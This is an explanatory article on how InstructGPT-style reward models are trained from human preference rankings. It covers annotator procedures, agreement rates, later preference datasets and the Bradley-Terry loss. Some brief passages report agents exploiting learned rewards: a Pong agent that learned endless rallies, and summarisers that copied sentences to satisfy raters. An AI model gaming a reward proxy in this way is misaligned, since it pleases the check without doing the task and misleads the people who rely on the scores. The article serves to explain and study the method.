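# Reward models trained on human preference labels: the InstructGPT method and its use on question answering and reasoning

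## Background: how InstructGPT turned a text predictor into an assistant

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how highly a person would rate that answer. It learns from preference labels, which are people's judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Developers then use the number as the reward when they train a second network, the language model that people will use. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became standard after OpenAI used it in early 2022 to train its language model GPT-3 to follow a broad range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, which OpenAI named InstructGPT.

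### What a pretrained model does

GPT-3 began as a pretrained language model, also known as a base model. OpenAI ran a large body of internet text through the network and adjusted its parameters (its internal numerical weights, 175 billion of them in the largest version) so that it gave a higher probability to whatever token actually came next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. A network that predicts one token can also write: a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the single predictions:

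$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The same product, taken over only an answer's tokens, gives the probability that the model will write that answer after a given prompt.

This objective favours likely continuations, whether or not they answer the question, and on the web a question often appears in a list of questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when told to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts text that fits the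 pattern of some random webpage. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Ouyang and colleagues print two more pairs of outputs. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three writing assignments on other subjects, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt asked what a certain list in a short program was for, and GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and GPT-3 does answer the programming question about half the time. It also did noticeably better with a few-shot prompt, which places a few worked examples before the request. This suggests that the base model already had much of the ability but did not reliably use it when given a plain request.

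### Policy, reward and two ways to train

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Lambert's example is a thermostat, whose policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is colder than 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete answer, so the model itself is the policy.

A reward is a number that measures how good an action turned out to be. For example, a thermostat might get +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise.

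Supervised fine-tuning continues the base model's next-token training, but on answers that people wrote as examples. If the training data pair the Moon-landing request with a person's simple explanation, training adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to produce that explanation and others like it.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example answer. The policy produces answers of its own, each one receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. If the model writes two explanations of the Moon landing and they score 1.2 and −0.3, it becomes more likely to write in the manner of the first. Formally, let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$, which weights each answer's reward by the probability of that answer and averages over the $N$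 training prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_i)\, r(x_i, y)$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes some weaknesses of training a model only to imitate human-written examples. The next-token objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the human examples, including the poor ones. The second kind of training uses a reward, which applies to the answer as a whole and can mark it as bad, something a set of good examples can't do.

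The reward is hard to define. An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for "a good explanation for a six-year-old". People could in principle score every answer by hand, but reinforcement learning needs far too many answers for that. One early set of experiments on language models used two million per training run. Instead, people judge a few tens of thousands of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It can then score as many answers as training requires.

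### The three stages of InstructGPT

InstructGPT uses these pieces in a fixed order, starting with demonstrations. About 40 contractors hired by OpenAI wrote the answers they thought a model should give, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Most of the project's prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT in a web interface. For the very first models, the contractors also had to write prompts, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably having learned that it didn't follow them.

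Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI built the reward model from a copy of the SFT model. It replaced the final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training a full-size reward model could be unstable.

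In the last stage, the SFT model, now called the policy, answers prompts from a third set of 31,000 that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model. A developer can repeat the second and third stages by collecting new rankings of the improved policy's answers, though most of OpenAI's comparisons used answers from supervised models.

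All this took little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that were hard to reach by prompting, because with under 2% of the computation and data of pretraining it can teach a model little that is new. That fits the half-right GPT-3 answers above. It also matters for question answering and reasoning, where it raises the question of whether a preference score can make a model's answers more correct or only better presented.

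### Where the method came from

None of the stages was new in 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues call their work a direct application of existing techniques. They trace these techniques back to work that did not involve language.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward function from these choices while the agent trained on the network's current estimate. Others had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings, mostly in much simpler settings. This method made the idea practical for deep reinforcement learning by requiring human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight robotics tasks,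 agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

The more telling demonstration was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like one. The experiments also gave an early warning that an agent may maximise a learned reward that captures only part of the task. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start and none during training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

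Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Very little data was enough to tune style. After 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

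On summarization, the researchers called the models trained with 60,000 labels "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred the output to human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news. A reward model learns what raters do, which can differ from what its designers intend. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were mainly checking for copied text, a fast way to make sure a summary is accurate, and that the model had learned to satisfy this check. The copied summaries were in fact mostly accurate.

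Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and supervised the raters much more closely, training them and repeatedly checking that their choices agreed with the researchers' own. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, for a total of 64,832 comparisons. They started from a supervised fine-tuned model, collected comparisons, trained a reward model and then applied PPO, the order InstructGPT would later use. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only had supervised training. Some of the gain came from length, since the models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, and the larger 6.7-billion-parameter model was still preferred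 to the human summaries about 65% of the time.

InstructGPT's own contribution was to cover many tasks with a single reward model. Summarisation is one task with a fairly clear idea of success, whereas OpenAI's customers asked for stories, brainstorming, rewriting, chat, and answers to questions.

### The results in 2022

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt.

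These figures combine the effects of the demonstrations and the reward model. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, isolates the reward model's effect. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of these comparisons. The margin comes from the rankings and reinforcement learning, the only differences between the two models.

Because the judges came from the same team whose preferences had trained the model, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an instruction-following model, but the results were much the same on prompts written for GPT-3. These comparisons measured only which answers people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer, so they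 are not evidence that the small model knew more than the large one. Even the largest InstructGPT accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories.

OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the difference between the tasks in academic datasets and customers' requests. Only about 18% of those requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

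OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its programming interface in January 2022, and later that year it trained ChatGPT with the same methods and a slightly different way of collecting data. By 2026 the three-stage recipe had become one part of a longer process. In the version that Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, developers train many specialist models and merge them into one, and much of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards that a program computes. According to Lambert, preference scores still play a large role even in reasoning models. On open-ended tasks, developers now use them alongside written rubrics that a language model applies, an approach that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

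## How annotators' rankings are collected

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model to predict its contractors' rankings, so the contractors' oversights and disagreements also affected what the model learned.

### One labelling task

Ouyang and colleagues include screenshots of the web page the contractors used. In their example, the prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and the outputs are several summaries of research on parrots. Contractors first had to work out what the writer of the prompt wanted. Many prompts were plain instructions, but some only showed a few examples of a pattern or gave the opening of a text to continue. Contractors skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear, and generally also if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

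The page then shows the outputs one at a time. The contractor rates the overall quality of each from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answers yes/no questions about it. The questions cover whether the output fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant, gives harmful advice, contains violence or expresses a moral judgement. They also cover whether it makes up information and whether it keeps to explicit constraints, such as a length limit.

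On the final screen, all the outputs for the prompt appear together, and the contractor sorts them from best to worst. Two outputs of similar quality can share a rank, and OpenAI encouraged such ties.

Only the rankings supplied training data for the reward model. OpenAI used the ratings and flags to help compare finished models. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so a ranking of four outputs with two tied gives five preference labels. Contractors ranked many outputs at once to save time, since they could produce 36 comparisons by reading nine answers rather than the 72 in 36 separate pairs.

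The contractor had not written the prompt and could not see where the answer would appear, so each preference label in this data is a guess at what a customer would have wanted.

### What the contractors had to prefer

OpenAI rewrote its instructions to contractors several times during the project. It asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation order reflects what they care about, but that using it in training would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse, which they left to later work.

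For question answering, the annotators whose rankings trained the reward model could rank a fuller answer with a small error above a shorter, accurate one. The evaluators had a stricter rule, but they could still prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject was not high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. Their instructions also said that if a question falsely assumes that Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the assumption rather than reply that the matter is unclear.

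The wording of such instructions can affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honest admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges on easy questions. For example, its answer to what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

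### Who the contractors were

OpenAI recruited its roughly 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part screening test. In the first two parts, they flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared their labels with their own. In the third, they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. In the fourth, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 on the third, but the final choice was subjective.

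Two of the four parts of the screening test selected people who already agreed with the researchers. After hiring the labelers, the researchers trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore reflects the preferences of OpenAI's researchers as well as those of the labelers.

Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. Nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The screening tested sensitivity and general judgement and had no part devoted to mathematics, science or programming.

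### The prompts they ranked

The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, with 26,584 from customers and 6,623 written by labelers. OpenAI took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. It also kept customers in the training set out of the validation set, so that it could check the reward model on requests from customers whose prompts weren't used in training.

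Contractors sorted the customers' prompts by type. The largest group, at 45.6%, was generation, or writing something new, such as an advertisement or a story. Brainstorming made up 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Open question answering, where the model must supply the facts, made up 12.4%. Illustrative prompts for this type include "Who built the statue of liberty?" and a request to explain how to take the derivative of the sine function. Closed question answering, where the prompt contains the material or the possible answers, made up 2.6%.

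The open questions were short, and half had 18 tokens or fewer. Mathematics and code had no separate category, and Ouyang and colleagues describe code as a tiny minority of the fine-tuning data. The rankings therefore contained some evidence about which factual answers people like and very little about multi-step reasoning.

### How far the contractors agreed

The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, whereas two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The held-out group, whom OpenAI hired only to test the finished models, agreed on 77.3 ± 1.3%. This group took no screening test, so screening can't explain the level of agreement. Both groups' rates are similar to the 73 ± 4% that Stiennon and colleagues measured among researchers comparing summaries.

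A simple calculation turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose that one answer in each pair is really better and that every contractor independently picks the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. Two contractors agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = 0.726$$

This gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.16$, or about one wrong label in six. For the held-out group it gives 0.13.

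But the same 72.6% would also appear if contractors always agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%, because the answers were equally good or the choice was a matter of taste. If the disagreements are mistakes, a majority vote of three contractors would cut the error rate from 16% to about 7%. If they are random choices, the vote would only give an arbitrary result on more than half the pairs. Presumably both occur, but OpenAI's data can't be used to separate them, because to save money it had only one contractor label most comparisons. Even a perfect reward model would match a single contractor's choice only about 84% of the time if the disagreements are mistakes, and 73% if they are random choices.

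Random mistakes partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but shared mistakes don't. If most contractors overlook the same wrong step in a calculation, the reward model will learn not to penalize it. The contractors will also agree with each other, so high agreement on factual questions doesn't show that their rankings are correct.

### Why rankings and not ratings

OpenAI trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings, although the contractors also rated every output from 1 to 7. Ratings need a common scale, but one contractor's 5 may be another's 6, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. A ranking records only which answer is better, so a contractor's general strictness doesn't affect it. However, it doesn't show how much better the answer is, so a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one.

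Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, examined whether rating answers and comparing them lead to the same preferences. They had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 was preferred to one rated 4.

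The two formats gave different results on about 59% of the 500 pairs that people had judged in both. In most of these cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, or a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of the mismatch must be noise, since a fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit where just one side had chosen "equal".

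Some of the difference between ratings and direct comparisons seems to come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated each answer separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Ratings produced ties on 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct comparisons, and ties are useless for training on pairs.

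Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings. They had too few human labels, so they used 24,600 ratings and 46,500 rankings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the picks with answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003. Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings.

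However, when people judged the same systems by giving ratings, the ratings-trained model improved on plain Alpaca by 5 percentage points and the rankings-trained one by 4.3. Each model beat the other when judged with the kind of feedback it was trained on. The rankings also cost $600 to collect, compared with $150 for the ratings. The experiment shows that rankings suit a developer who also measures success by comparison, as OpenAI did, but not that they carry better information about quality in general.

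### Preference data since InstructGPT

OpenAI's rankings covered its customers' prompts, and other developers soon built public, general-purpose preference data sets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how these changed. The first, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and the volunteer-built Open Assistant (2023), had simple prompts and limited quality control. In late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar replaced human annotators with GPT-4. Its labels were better than careless human ones, but they could be no more accurate than GPT-4 itself, and they reflected its tendency to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. HelpSteer, from the same period, kept human annotators and trained and checked them more thoroughly.

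Two data sets from 2025 take these approaches much further. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference at the chip company NVIDIA, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) assembled SynPref-40M at the AI developer Skywork AI.

| | InstructGPT | HelpSteer3-Preference | SynPref-40M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 answers each | 40,476 pairs | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation |
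| Human annotators | About 40 | Over 6,400 | Fewer than 20 |
| People per comparison | Mostly one | Three to five | None for most pairs |
| Mathematics, science and code | No separate category | 12.2% science, technology, engineering and mathematics; 21.9% code | 7.5% mathematics; 32.7% code |
| Use of AI in labelling | None | Forbidden | AI models labelled or checked most pairs |

NVIDIA's suppliers recruited specialists to annotate HelpSteer3-Preference. Science and mathematics annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed experience as software engineers. All annotators could search the web but not consult a language model. Each chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, which preserves some information that would be missing from a plain ranking. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of each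 pair, but discarded the pair if even these were far apart.

After the researchers removed the outliers and the most disputed pairs, agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because of this filtering, the figure can't be compared with InstructGPT's 72.6%. On prompts where the answer depends on taste, such filtering makes the data cleaner by removing the cases where people differ.

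The annotators' guidelines put overall helpfulness first and correctness second, and explain how to weigh one error against another. For example, when the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, annotators should prefer an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong over one that names England but gets both right. For code, annotators also judged whether a program had enough comments and followed a good style. This may be why a reward model trained only on the code portion of the data picked the correct program over an incorrect one just 54.8% of the time on one benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. Expert preference labels may therefore be a poor guide to correctness when the experts also judge other qualities.

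### How far AI labels replace human ones

SynPref-40M started from existing public data, more than 99% of which contained prompts or answers written by language models. In the first stage, a language model described each pair, including the type of task and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators checked a portion of the pairs against these descriptions. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. Language models then labelled more pairs, using up to eight similar human-checked examples for each. A reward model was trained on these labels, and the next round concentrated on pairs like those where it still disagreed with the human labels. There were eight rounds in total.

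In the second stage, reward models from the first stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, with help from language models but no human annotators. This kept only the pairs whose original labels matched the reward models' predictions.

Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The true number may be far lower, because the team averaged 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Either way, people checked at most a few percent of the data.

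In a single-round test, Liu and colleagues found that letting language models filter new data without human examples raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers did little better than the models, improving the score by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had written guidance, search engines and language models improved it by 3.2.

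The researchers also relabelled the human-checked pairs using several methods. On objective questions, language models alone matched the original labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and language models guided by similar human-labelled examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because people with AI help made the original labels.

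In 2025, researchers disagreed about the role left for human annotators. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models could replace specialist annotators, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring such specialists despite having the strongest models. Liu and colleagues reported that language models were already more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code, where the annotators were often not experts. Their procedure for those subjects had also moved away from asking annotators for their preferences. The language model judged whether each solution was correct, and the annotator saw that verdict when reading the answer.

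## How rankings become a score: training the reward model

A preference label records that a contractor preferred one answer to another, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer, including answers nobody has ranked. Training adjusts the reward model so that the differences between its scores match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

### A language model with a different last layer

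At each token of a text, a language model such as GPT-3 computes a list of a few thousand numbers that represents the text up to that point. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns this list into one value for each token in the vocabulary, and these values become the next-token probabilities. To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and add a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If $h(x, y)$ is the list after the network has read prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the score is

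$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $w$ holds the new layer's weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\theta$ denotes all the parameters of the network. Training adjusts the whole network along with the new layer, so the list can come to represent whatever helps predict preferences.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's earlier summarization system from public models and documented how this works in practice. The new layer starts with random weights, so the first scores are meaningless. The network produces a number at every token, but training uses only the one at the end-of-text token, where the answer is complete. In one example, the numbers ran from −4.87 at the first token to −7.04 a little later and 0.65 at the end, and only the 0.65 was a valid score. A ten-line calculation therefore gets one score for the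 whole solution and none for individual lines. Researchers later tried to remove this limitation in reward models for reasoning.

### From choices to a loss

To learn from choices, the developer needs an assumption about how scores produce them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Lambert derives the reward model's training objective from it as follows. Each answer has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and the chance that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

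$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Strengths must be positive, but a network can output any number, so the score $r$ is defined by $p = e^r$. For a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_w}$ gives

$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

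The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser, compares the score to an Elo rating. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

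The assumption is strong. Under it, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences need not obey this rule, and some fit no set of scores. The gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is, so a small flaw that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a large merit that only some people care about.

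Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and negating it gives a quantity to minimise, called the loss. For one pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. It is close to 0 when the preferred answer's score, $r_w$, is far higher than the rejected answer's score, $r_l$. It is 0.693 when the scores are equal, and it keeps growing as the rejected answer's score rises further above the preferred answer's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

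For a ranking of $K$ answers, Ouyang and colleagues average this loss over all the pairs:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

They then average the loss over prompts. The fraction in front divides each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked answers (36 pairs) doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs).

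### A worked example

Suppose a contractor ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The scores match the contractor's ranking, but training continues to adjust the model.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 | 0.182 |
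| A over D | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The six losses average 0.264. If all four scores were equal, the average would be 0.693.

The last column is the size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly a pair pushes its two scores apart. It equals $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. The push for B and C, which the model barely separates, is five times that for A and D. If the contractor had put C above B, that pair's loss would be 0.974 and its push 0.622. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or scores closely.

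Each answer appears in three pairs, and the pushes add up. All three of A's pairs push its score up, for a total of 0.527. B gets two pushes up and one down, for a net of 0.291 up. C's net push is 0.291 down, and D's is 0.527 down. A and D therefore get the largest net pushes, although the middle pair, B and C, pushes hardest. In practice, training can't change one answer's score alone, because the model scores every answer with the same weights. Raising A's score also tends to raise the scores of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. This is how the model learns to score answers that no contractor has seen.

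### The arbitrary zero point

Adding 10 to every score in the example gives 12.0, 11.0, 10.5 and 9.5. The gaps stay the same, so the probabilities, losses and pushes do too. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the scores. The level could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because contractors only compared answers to the same prompt. As a result, the loss doesn't guarantee that an answer scoring 4 on one question is better than an answer scoring 2 on another.

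In practice, the level of the scores varies between training runs, even when the runs rank summaries similarly. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models four times with different random seeds. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs was about 2.4 for the mean score on the validation data, but only 0.3 percentage points for the accuracy.

Reinforcement learning uses the score itself as the reward, so OpenAI fixed the zero point before that stage. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the constant $b$ so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same with human-written summaries. A developer scores all the human-written answers and subtracts their mean from every future score. A positive score then means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration. The shift changes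 every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy has the highest. Without it, the policy's starting reward could be 0 or 10 depending on chance differences in how the reward model was trained.

This single constant doesn't correct for scores being generally higher on some prompts than on others. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the human-written summary of a Reddit post scored −1.66, while a summary from a model trained with PPO scored 2.87. Human-written summaries average 0, so this one may have scored low because it was poor or because the reward model generally gives low scores to summaries of that post.

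There is some evidence that scores can be compared across prompts, although the loss doesn't require this. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators rated answers to a set of test prompts from 1 to 7, and the reward model's average score rose with the rating. This is probably because the same weights score the answers to every prompt, so features such as clarity or relevance raise the score wherever they appear.

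### Why a prompt's pairs stay together

OpenAI got between 6 and 36 pairs from the rankings for each prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million in total before it removed ties. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset and trained on it, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones.

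In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. If the pairs are shuffled, that answer can take part in eight separate weight updates. The reward model was already prone to overfit when it saw the data a second time, and shuffling repeated each answer within the first pass. The researchers therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example, so they contributed to the same update. The model then stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on validation data was much better.

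This arrangement also saves computation. The network scores each of the nine answers once, and the program then calculates the differences for all 36 pairs. If the network processed each pair separately, it would have to produce 72 scores, two for each pair.

Each update used a batch of 64 prompts, which could contain at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. With about 33,000 prompts, training took around 520 updates.

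Some developers model the ranking as a whole instead of splitting it into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert describes, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, until none remain. With the four scores above, the chance of picking A first is 60%, the chance of then picking B is 55%, and the chance of then picking C over D is 73%. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of 24%. If all orders were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 4%. With only two answers, Plackett–Luce is the same as Bradley–Terry. The developers of Starling, an early family of open chat models, used a loss based on Plackett–Luce.

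### Size, starting point and training time

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was unstable, which made it less suitable as the starting point for the value function, a network that PPO uses to predict the reward the policy will receive. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the value function would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to policies as strong as those trained with the larger reward model.

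A year later, Meta instead started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. *Llama 2* warns that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts. This risk is plausible in question answering, where a small reward model may fail to detect that a large policy's confident answer is false. OpenAI's finding that the small model was good enough doesn't rule this out, because most of OpenAI's prompts were for open-ended writing.

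Larger reward models predict preferences better. In the summarization experiments of Huang and colleagues, accuracy rose from 62.8% with 1 billion parameters to 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. Meta also found that accuracy increased with model size and the amount of data, and that it had not levelled off at over a million comparisons. By 2025, Wang and colleagues were training reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference from a 70-billion-parameter model.

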